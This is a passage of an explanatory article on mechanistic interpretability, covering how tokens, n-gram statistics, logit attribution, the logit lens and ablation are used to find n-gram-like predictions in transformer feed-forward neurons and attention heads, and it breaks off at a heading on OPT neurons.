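# Reading n-gram-like token predictions from the feed-forward layers and attention heads of language models

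## N-grams, logits and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the values in a running list of numbers, and a final step turns that list into probabilities. Training on large amounts of text sets the numbers inside the layers, so it takes research to find out which part of the network produced a given prediction. This research is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to reverse engineering a complicated binary into readable source code.

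In several trained models, researchers have found single layers, neurons or attention heads that raise the score of particular next pieces of text after particular earlier ones, such as the ending "-ing" after a verb stem or the last word of a stock phrase. Such a part behaves a bit like a row in an n-gram table, a much older kind of language model that predicts the next word by counting what followed the previous one or two. These findings are easier to state than to establish, because there are several ways to read off what a part of a network does, and the reading may not match what happens when researchers remove the part.

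### Tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model takes in and predicts. Some are whole words, and others are punctuation marks or fragments such as "ing". A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. Most recent models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes as the most common method.

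Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, a draft chapter of their textbook, work through the procedure on the tiny corpus "set new new renew reset renew". Training starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours inside words, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. Here "n" and "e" appear together four times, and no other pair is more frequent, so "ne" becomes a symbol. On the next count, "ne" and "w" are the most frequent pair, so "new" joins the vocabulary. After two more merges, counting pairs has also produced a symbol for "re" at the start of a word, which is an English prefix.

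Common endings can enter the vocabulary the same way. Linguists divide "worked" into the root "work" and the affix "-ed", and "washing" into "wash" and "-ing". Sequences as frequent as "ed" and "ing" are good candidates for a merge. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them, so a given string is always split the same way.

Tokenisers split words into stem and ending less regularly than these examples suggest. Real vocabularies have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that at that size most English words have their own token and only the rarer ones are split. "Walking" is very probably a single token in most models. Capitals and spaces also affect the split. In the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token after a space, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is "Any" plus "how".

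When BPE splits a word, it follows frequency rather than grammar. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) makes this point about a heavily inflected language, and adds that frequent sequences in English may coincide more often with words, stems or affixes. Even in English the match is loose. *ByteSpan* (2025) presents tokenisers based on an information-based principle, and its English versions matched the boundaries between stems and affixes better than BPE did at every vocabulary size. The benchmark skips any word whose proper pieces are missing from the vocabulary, which can skew the score, but a check found similar coverage for most of the tokenisers compared. So a component that raises "ing" after certain fragments may reflect a spelling pattern only loosely tied to verb grammar.

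### N-gram tables

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens: two for a bigram, three for a trigram. The same word also stands for a model that predicts the last token of such a sequence from the n−1 before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the estimate for a bigram as a ratio of counts:

P(b | a) = C(a b) / C(a)

C(a b) is the number of times b comes directly after a in a corpus, and C(a) is the number of times a occurs. One of their examples uses 9,332 sentences from a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. "I" occurs 2,533 times there and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. The probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66, and that of "food" after "Chinese" is 0.52. The example counts words, but the arithmetic is the same for tokens.

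Some of these numbers reflect grammar, since a verb usually follows "to", and others reflect the habits of people looking for dinner. Both have the same form in the table, so a match between a network component and a bigram does not by itself show whether training has produced a rule or a memorised phrase.

These tables grow fast. The restaurant corpus has 1,446 distinct words, so there are about 2.1 million possible pairs. Jurafsky and Martin print the counts for 64 of these pairs, and half of the counts are zero, even though they chose words that go together. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. The infini-gram project avoids storing such a table by computing n-gram probabilities of any length on demand from a corpus of 5 trillion tokens. A transformer contains neither a corpus nor a table, so if it predicts like an n-gram model in some situation,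 its weights must store something like the counts in compressed form, and we can ask where in the weights they are.

A skip-trigram is a looser pattern made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next token, with any number of tokens between the first two. For example, if "both" appeared a little earlier and the current token is "cats", then "and" is more likely to come next.

### The residual stream and what adds to it

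Inside a transformer each token starts as an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) from a table with one entry per token in the vocabulary. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. At the last position, after the last layer, the stream is therefore a plain sum:

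x = e + Σ aₕ + Σ mₗ

Here e is the embedding of the current token, aₕ is the output of attention head h at this position, and mₗ is the output of feed-forward layer l. In some models, the sum also includes a vector for the position in the text and a few constants.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including that one, then converts the match between the query and each key into a weight for that position. It also computes a "value" vector at each of these positions, takes their weighted average, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The heads of one layer do all this in parallel. Code and textbooks usually stack the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show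 that this product exactly equals a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to ask what a single head adds.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. (Papers also call it the MLP or the FFN.) It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, and each neuron comes with two vectors. The key vector decides when the neuron fires: take its dot product with the layer's input, that is, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, then put the sum through a simple nonlinear function g. The value vector is what the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to how strongly it fires. For the whole layer this gives

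m = Σ g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

with one term for each neuron i, where x now stands for the stream as it enters the layer, after rescaling. Llama-style models multiply in a second, gating product, and the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

A feed-forward layer works on a single position, so earlier tokens can affect it only through information that attention heads have already moved there. It can act like a bigram table using the current token alone. To act like a trigram table, it also needs an attention head earlier in the model to have moved in information about the previous token.

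Elhage and colleagues used the additive form to locate n-gram-like behaviour in the smallest transformers. A model with no layers has only an embedding matrix W_E and a final matrix W_U. The product W_U W_E has one entry for every pair of current and next token, and training can at best make these entries approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, because e is always one of the terms in the sum. In larger models this path is no longer a full bigram table, since other parts of the model also capture some bigram statistics. It seems to help most with pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A model with one layer of attention heads is a bigram model plus a set of skip-trigram models, because each head can use information about one earlier token to change the odds of the next one.

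All of that holds for toy models with only attention heads. Elhage and colleagues write that they had much less success with feed-forward layers, and call this a major weakness of their work. In ordinary transformers, every attention layer comes with a feed-forward layer, so a large part of the sum was still unexplained.

### From the stream to probabilities

Two operations turn the finished stream into the model's scores. The final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. In the older variant, layer normalisation, it first subtracts the average of the entries. The unembedding matrix W_U then produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token t has its own row in W_U, the unembedding vector uₜ, and the logit of t is the dot product of uₜ with the normalised stream.

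Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₜ is the logit of t and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose one adds the same constant c to every logit. Each exponential then picks up a factor exp(c), above and below the line, and the factor cancels:

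exp(zₜ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zₜ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = P(t)

No probability has changed. Only differences between logits matter, and the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Since the stream is a sum and a dot product distributes over sums, one can split a logit into pieces. Write s for the number by which the final normalisation divides. The other steps in the normalisation (the learned weights, and the subtraction of the average where there is one) are linear, so one can fold them into the unembedding vectors beforehand. The logit of token t is then

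zₜ = uₜ · x / s

and putting in the sum for x gives

zₜ = (uₜ · e) / s + Σ (uₜ · aₕ) / s + Σ (uₜ · mₗ) / s

If we hold s fixed at its value on this input and absorb it into uₜ as well, each component's share of the logit is the dot product of its output with uₜ, the unembedding vector of t. This is called direct logit attribution. The shares add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant for each token if the normalisation has a bias term. We can split a feed-forward layer's share among its neurons in the same way.

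The shares need careful interpretation. The scale s depends on the whole stream, so removing a component changes s and therefore every other component's share. The change in s alone does not reorder the tokens, but it widens or narrows the gaps between their logits. The shares also measure only direct effects. If a head's output serves mainly as input for a later layer, that use appears in the later layer's share instead of the head's. Tracing a route through several components takes other tools, such as jet paths, which isolate the route by a generalised Taylor expansion. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by adding the negative of an earlier component's output. An early layer can then have a large positive share and a later one a large negative share, though together they have no effect on the output.

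The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole stream partway up. One stops after some layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding as if the network ended there, and looks at which tokens come out on top. In terms of the derivation above, this gives the sum of all the shares up to that layer, with a scale computed from the unfinished stream. The technique goes back to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", for instance, the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers, before the model settled on a comma. (The text in fact went on with "billion".)

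Researchers also apply the lens to other vectors, such as the output of a single layer or the value vector of a single neuron. A value vector is part of the model's weights, so applying the lens to it requires no input text.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable. It failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open models. The paper attributes part of this failure to representational drift, which the additive form does not rule out. Layers may represent the same feature differently, and the final unembedding fits only the last layer's representation.

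Drift does not change a component's direct contribution to the logit of t, which is the dot product of the component's output with uₜ regardless of what later layers do. But drift does make it unreliable to infer from the top tokens for a vector in the middle of the network that the vector's role there is to promote those tokens. Its main effect may come through later layers that use it for something else.

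### A worked example

Suppose the text so far ends in "walk" and only three tokens can follow: "ing", "ed" and "s". Three components add to the stream, and direct logit attribution gives the shares in the first three rows. The numbers are invented.

| | "ing" | "ed" | "s" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "walk" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention head | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
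| Logit | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Logit without the feed-forward share | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability without the feed-forward share | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The exponentials of the three logits are about 24.5, 10.0 and 2.7, which sum to 37.2, so the probability of "ing" is 24.5 divided by 37.2, or 0.66. Without the feed-forward contribution, the probability of "ing" falls to 0.30 and the model predicts "ed" instead.

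Removing the feed-forward layer lowers the logit of "ing" by 2.0, but the layer also added 0.5 to "ed" and 0.5 to "s". Its contribution is therefore 0.5 to every token plus an extra 1.5 to "ing", and adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. The margin, which is the logit of the token of interest minus the highest logit among the other tokens, excludes this shared amount. Here, removing the layer lowers the margin from 0.9 (3.2 minus 2.3) to −0.6 (1.2 minus 1.8), a drop of 1.5. A layer that added 2.0 to all three tokens would contribute just as much to the "ing" logit but would have no effect on the prediction.

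The attention head is a clearer example of this. It adds 0.2 to the "ing" logit but lowers the probability of "ing", because it adds much more to the "ed" logit. Without the head, the logits are 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the probability of "ing" rises from 0.66 to 0.74.

The example leaves out how the shares in a real model depend on each other. If the head sits below the feed-forward layer, removing the head changes the layer's input and may change all three numbers in the layer's row. Later components can also make up for part of a loss, an effect known as self-repair. Measuring the effect of removing a component therefore requires running the model again without it.

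### Taking a component out

Ablation means replacing a component's output with another value while the model runs, without changing the component's weights, and measuring the effect. The three usual replacements are a vector of zeros (zero ablation, as in the table above), the component's average output over some set of texts (mean ablation), and its output on a different text drawn at random (resample ablation).

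Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Replacing a value deletes information, as intended, but it can also insert false information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different input or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. Replacing a layer's normal output with zeros may well create such an unfamiliar combination, and part of the resulting damage then doesn't reflect what the layer contributed.

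To estimate how large that part is, Li and Janson compare the usual methods with what they call optimal ablation, which replaces the component with whichever constant does the least harm on the task. They test GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. These figures cannot exceed 100%, because no other constant can do less harm, so the finding is how far below 100% they fall. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the usual methods measure.

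The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. As a standard of comparison, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The resulting ranking of components had a correlation of 0.825 with the ranking under mean ablation and 0.590 with the ranking under zero ablation. These figures come from one task in one small model from 2019, so they may not carry over. Still, it seems safest to treat the damage from zero ablation as an upper bound on what a component contributes.

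The result of mean ablation depends on which texts go into the average, and this matters particularly for n-gram-like functions. Suppose the feed-forward layer in the "walk" example adds 0.5 on average to each of the three tokens' logits over ordinary text. Mean ablation then gives the same probabilities as zero ablation, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But if a researcher averages over a test set in which "ing" is the right continuation of every prompt, and the layer responds to all of them in the same way, the average is 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is what the layer was already adding. Replacing its output with that average changes nothing, so the layer wrongly appears to have no effect.

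Ablation can also test whether a set of components is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The set is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off. Li and Janson use sufficiency to define the search for a "circuit", a small part of the network that is enough to recover the model's performance on a task.

In the example, the feed-forward layer is both necessary and sufficient for "ing" to be the top token. Without it, the top token is "ed", and its share alone gives logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which give "ing" a probability of 0.69. A component can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the model had a second feed-forward layer with the same shares as the first. Either layer alone would still make "ing" the top token, so each is sufficient, but removing either one would leave "ing" on top,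 so neither is necessary. An experimenter who ablates components one at a time and checks only the top token would see no change, and might conclude that neither layer has anything to do with "ing". The probability of "ing" does fall, however, from 0.90 with both layers to 0.66 with one. A head that brings the previous token to the current position for a later layer to use can be necessary but not sufficient. Removing it can ruin the prediction, even though its own output doesn't predict any token.

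### Three questions for every case

Claims about n-gram-like components come from quite different procedures, so it helps to ask of each claim what the researchers read, from which model, and how they tested that reading.

Researchers may have read token predictions from weights or from activations. Applying the unembedding to a neuron's value vector shows which tokens the neuron would promote if it fired. It does not show when the neuron fires, or whether its contribution is large enough to matter next to the other contributions to the logits. Activations on real text can show both, but only for the texts that were run through the model.

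The methods work better on some models than on others. The logit lens, for example, has failed on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Tokenisers also differ between models, so a component that completes a word in one model may have no counterpart in another that encodes the whole word as a single token.

Any vector of the right length, even a random one, produces a list of top tokens when multiplied by the unembedding. With 50,000 tokens to choose from and a reader who is good at spotting themes, some of these lists will look meaningful by chance. A component's share of the logit on real text is better evidence, and its share of the margin is better still. Of these tests, only ablation shows how the rest of the model behaves without the component.

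## Feed-forward neurons as memories of phrases and next tokens

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but early research on these models dealt mostly with attention. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each feed-forward neuron is a small memory, whose key vector detects a pattern in the text so far and whose value vector holds a prediction of the next token. Such a neuron would resemble a row in an n-gram table, with the pattern as the row's label and the value vector in place of its counts.

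The formula for the layer already has this form, since the output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An older kind of network, the key-value memory, computes nearly the same thing. It compares the input with a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values, but it applies a softmax to the match scores first, so the weights always sum to 1. A feed-forward layer has no such limit, and hundreds of its neurons can be strongly active at once. The two are similar only in their formulas, and even a layer with random weights has this similarity. Experiments are needed to show whether the memories in a trained model contain anything readable.

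### Which texts make a neuron fire

Geva and colleagues studied one model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 65,536 neurons, 4,096 in each layer, and they sampled 10 at random from each layer. They then fed the model every prefix of every sentence in its training set. "I love dogs", for example, gives the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each sampled neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation.

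Graduate students in language processing read these prefixes, one student per neuron, and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. They called a pattern shallow if it involved wording, such as a shared last word, and semantic if it involved topic. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern.

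For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in the word "press". It is a verb in some of them ("It requires players to press") and a noun in others ("At the post-match press"), so the neuron seems to respond to the word regardless of its part of speech. Two of the other four prefixes end in "switched", which fits neither pattern the annotator found.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. The example prefixes for one neuron in layer 1 all end in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron fires in sentences that are about television shows but share little wording. Some neurons combine the two kinds of pattern, such as one in layer 6 that fires on military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

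A second experiment used no annotators. For each of 1,600 neurons, the researchers deleted the first, the last or a random token from the 50 prefixes that activated it most. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, and this effect was weaker in the upper layers. This fits the annotations, since a neuron that detects a final word should activate less without it.

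The annotation criterion was lenient, since only three of the 25 prefixes had to share a pattern, and Geva and colleagues did not compare the results with those for random key vectors. They argue that three sentences drawn at random would be unlikely to share a pattern. But the 25 prefixes were selected because their internal vectors point most nearly in the key vector's direction. Similar texts tend to have similar vectors, so even a random direction would probably select some texts that resemble each other.

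### Which tokens a neuron promotes

The second half of the account concerns the value vectors. The researchers multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix and took the token with the highest score. The model's nonlinear function, ReLU, never gives a negative activation, so the activation can scale the scores but cannot change their order. They then compared this top token with the word that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly in the training text. If the neuron works like a row in an n-gram table, the two should often match.

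In layers 1 to 10 they almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%. A word picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

That chance level is easy to beat because some words are much more common than others. Always guessing "the" would beat it many times over. And 3.5% of a layer is only about 143 of its 4,096 neurons. But an exact match is a strict test, since most prefixes have several good continuations and the training text contains just one of them. A softer measure, the rank of the actual next word in the neuron's list, also improved in the upper layers. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may work in a different space from the output, in which case the unembedding is the wrong tool for reading them. The same drift makes the logit lens unreliable.

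They also looked at the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token, of which 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token really did follow at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. Some of the matches are much closer than that:

| Layer | Top token of the value vector | Share of the 50 strongest prefixes that continue with it | End of one such prefix |
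|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | "part" | 92% | "owing in large" |
| 16 | "line" | 84% | "one ship of the" |
| 15 | "each" | 68% | "when bees and wasps resemble" |
| 16 | "played" | 16% | "a depressed man (" |
| 12 | "jail" | 4% | "sentenced to twenty days in" |

The neurons for "part" and "line" look like memories of the stock phrases "in large part" and "ship of the line". They are the study's best evidence for n-gram-like memories, but they come from a group chosen for its confident predictions, and 54 neurons in that group had no match. The model's tokens are also whole words, so "walking" is a single token and the study could not have found a neuron that adds "ing" to "walk".

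### From single memories to a layer's output

If single neurons stored the model's predictions, a layer's output should often have the same top token as one of its neurons. Geva and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set. On a typical prefix, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active. In every layer, the summed output's top token differed from every neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases.

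In most cases, the layer's top token is not the top token of any single neuron. This can easily happen when the neurons' outputs are added together. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score for "cat" and 2 to "dog", while another adds 3 to "car" and 2 to "dog". "Dog" then has the highest total, 4, though it ranked second for both neurons.

The remaining cases, at most about a third, are not all evidence that a single memory dominates. In 60% of them the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the input was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns. Some of these cases could also be coincidence, because in a layer of 4,096 neurons, some are likely to have "the" as their top token.

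The model then adds the layer's output to the residual stream. In the vast majority of cases, the stream's top token stayed the same after this addition, even though the layer's own top token was usually a different one. When the stream's top token did change, it rarely became the layer's top token. More often it became a third token that was top in neither the stream nor the layer's output. The researchers therefore conjectured that feed-forward layers may work by veto, lowering the leading candidate's score so that another token replaces it.

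### Neurons that promote concepts

A follow-up study reached a different view. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's effect on the logit of token t into two factors:

sₜ = cᵢ (uₜ · vᵢ)

The product in brackets, which they call the static score, depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. The activation cᵢ, the dynamic coefficient, changes with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the neuron's output multiplies the unnormalised probability of t by exp(sₜ).

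They write that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, but this ignores the softmax's denominator. A neuron can give a token a positive score and still make it less probable if it gives other likely tokens higher scores, as the attention head does in the "walk" example.

To examine the static scores, the researchers sampled 10 value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2, and listed the top 30 tokens for each. Annotators looked for patterns that covered at least four of the 30. This time the researchers used random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones as a control. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, 37% did, compared with 16% for random vectors. Most of the patterns in real vectors were semantic. One list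 included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", while another consisted of relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose".

The control supports the method, but the results need caution because a reader finds a theme for roughly one token in six even when the GPT-2 vector is meaningless. The patterns also differ from those of the first study. They occur in all layers, including the lower ones where agreement with the next word was close to zero. They are mostly groups of related words, so a neuron that promotes drinks in general, for example, resembles a topic model more than a bigram table.

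Whole layer outputs were harder to read than single value vectors. Annotators could match only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7% in the Wikipedia model to a pattern, excluding patterns made up of stop words and punctuation. This would be expected if the output blends the contributions of many neurons.

To test the veto idea, Geva and colleagues compared two kinds of event in 2,000 validation examples. In a saturation event, a feed-forward layer lifts the model's eventual prediction to first place, where it stays. In an elimination event, a layer drops the leading candidate to a lower rank. For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions (activation size times value vector length) and recorded their scores for the promoted or dropped token. They ran this test on the Wikipedia model and on a 24-layer GPT-2.

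In GPT-2, the promoted tokens had an average score of 1.3 and a highest score of 8.5. The dropped tokens averaged 0.1, with a highest of 4.0 and a lowest of −3.6. The average for dropped tokens should be clearly negative if layers worked by veto, so it seems that a token loses first place mostly because other tokens gain. The Wikipedia model gave weaker support, as the averages for both kinds of event were close to zero. Its promoted tokens had a higher maximum than its dropped ones (1.2 against 0.5), but also a lower minimum (−0.8 against −0.5). These figures leave out the rivals' scores, so they don't give the margin. In the last few layers, however, some neurons sharply lowered the leading candidate's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to a small set of value vectors (1.7% of those in GPT-2) that promote either very rare or very common tokens.

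### Switching neurons on

In the 2022 study, the researchers also intervened in GPT-2. They searched its token lists for words like "safe", "thank" and "peace", picked ten value vectors by hand in under five minutes, and fixed their activations at 3, a high value for this model. They then had the model continue 1,225 prompts known to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

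This is causal evidence that the token lists reflect how the neurons affect the output, because someone who had read only the lists chose neurons that moved the output in the intended direction. Ten vectors drawn at random from those whose lists an automatic toxicity grader had rated as harmless had much less effect, reducing toxicity only to 52.7%. A harmless list is evidently a weaker guide than one full of polite or safety-related words. Neither result shows what these neurons do when their activations are not fixed at 3.

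Geva and colleagues also used the neurons to decide when the Wikipedia model could stop early. They grouped similar value vectors and used the groups active at each layer to guess whether the prediction was already final. Stopping when it seemed final saved 20% of the computation and gave the full model's prediction 94.1% of the time. Classifiers trained on the layers' vectors did about as well, so the active neurons are not the only source of this information.

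### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often fires for several unrelated things, so by the mid-2020s many researchers had stopped using neurons as their units of analysis and turned to units learned by a separate network. One such network, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, will stand for one thing. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

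The original neurons already provide a decomposition of this kind at no extra cost. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore put them through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They treated each activation as a feature and each value vector as its direction. In a second version they kept only the ten largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. They covered five models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google:

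| Test | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Automatic description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Removal of spurious cues | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

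Explained variance measures how well the features rebuild the original vectors, and the full set of neurons scores 1 by definition. Sparse probing trains a small classifier on a handful of features to detect a property such as sentiment. Automatic description uses GPT-4o to summarise the texts on which a feature fires and then predict from the summary whether it fires on new ones. Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", is spread over several features. The last test switches off the features tied to a misleading cue, such as gender when classifying professions, and checks whether a classifier then does better.

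Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders have only a very limited advantage over the neurons, and the scores support this. The autoencoder scores higher on the test of removing spurious cues, but the researchers found that test unstable. The neurons are less redundant, and most other differences in score are small compared with the uncertainty.

The column for random weights weakens the favourable reading, though. A feed-forward layer that has learned nothing scores 0.679 on automatic description, against 0.710 for trained neurons. The absolute scores are not very informative either. By the paper's description, GPT-4o labels 14 texts per feature, of which exactly two are active, so it would score 12 out of 14, or 0.86, by labelling them all inactive. In a test that edits one fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, every method had a success rate of around 1% or less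 on this layer. So neurons and autoencoders are about equally good on these measures, and on some of them neither is far from a baseline with nothing to interpret.

The human check also found many features without a clear pattern. One of the researchers judged 50 features from each method by the ten texts that activated each most strongly, without knowing which method a feature came from. The researcher found no clear pattern in 36 of the ordinary neurons, 32 of the features from the top-ten version, 35 from the autoencoder and 23 from the transcoder. The transcoder's advantage came largely from features for surface patterns such as particular words. In the 2020 study every neuron had a pattern, but the two studies used different models and standards. The 2020 study accepted a pattern shared by three of 25 texts, whereas this annotator required a clear theme.

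Neurons and transcoder features could differ despite having similar scores. When Ye and colleagues matched neurons with transcoder features by direction, 41% of the neurons and 66% of the features had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or produced features that the layer doesn't have.

Newer work suggests that counting features this way understates the neurons' role. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Features that closely match a single neuron are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire so often that they account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers. They also tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start, while the other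 features vary more.

The same study gives evidence against reading n-grams in particular from single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and used a probe to find the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each. The neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the text on which each selected unit fired most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and close to 0% for neurons. The neurons reacted to the phrases, but more strongly to something else. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which spreads its feed-forward layers over many "experts" and so has far more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

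This doesn't contradict the "ship of the line" neuron, because a few neurons can hold stock phrases even if most phrases have no neuron of their own. Geva and colleagues started from neurons and asked what each one detects, while Shabalin and Piotrowski started from phrases and asked whether each one has its own neuron.

### What a token list leaves out

A neuron's top tokens come from its value vector, but its key vector determines when it fires. The "jail" neuron has a clear top token, yet 48 of the 50 prefixes that activate it most strongly continue with a different word. Looking only at strong activations can also mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as coherent as transcoder features on the texts that activate them most, but noticeably less coherent over their whole activation range. Most annotation studies show people only the most strongly activating texts,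 where neurons look most coherent.

The list also doesn't show the size or sign of the activation. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that allows slightly negative values, and neurons with negative activations sometimes appear among the ten largest contributors in a layer. Such a neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises those at the bottom. Newer models with gated layers allow large negative activations, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count every neuron as two features with opposite outputs. The 2022 study found that the ten largest contributors typically made up only around 5% of the summed lengths of all the neurons' outputs. Much of the rest may cancel out, but a neuron can be among the strongest in its layer and still have little influence on the prediction.

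Testing whether a model needs a neuron requires ablation, and neither of the two studies by Geva's group removed any neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which examined subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is", and they measured the difference between the two logits. They ranked neurons by estimated effect, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text, and ablated them by replacing their activations with averages. With only about 200 neurons intact, the model kept nearly all of the difference between the logits, and without those neurons it lost nearly all of it. The test used sentences built from four simple templates and measured only the combined effect of the 200 neurons. Measuring how much any one of them matters, whether or not it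 has a readable token list, would take a separate ablation.

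## Neurons in OPT that detect single tokens and n-grams

Reading the texts that activate a neuron is slow, and Geva and colleagues had people do it for only 160 neurons of one model. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted activations instead. They recorded whether each feed-forward neuron fired on each token of a large body of text, ignoring how strongly it fired, and checked whether a handful of tokens could account for the firing. This takes so little compute that they ran it on a single GPU for OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

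The method depends on OPT's activation function, ReLU, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. A neuron whose value before ReLU is negative therefore adds nothing to the residual stream. This means a neuron can be counted as firing whenever its output is above zero, without choosing a threshold, and a neuron that fires always pushes the stream in the same direction.

### Neurons that never fired

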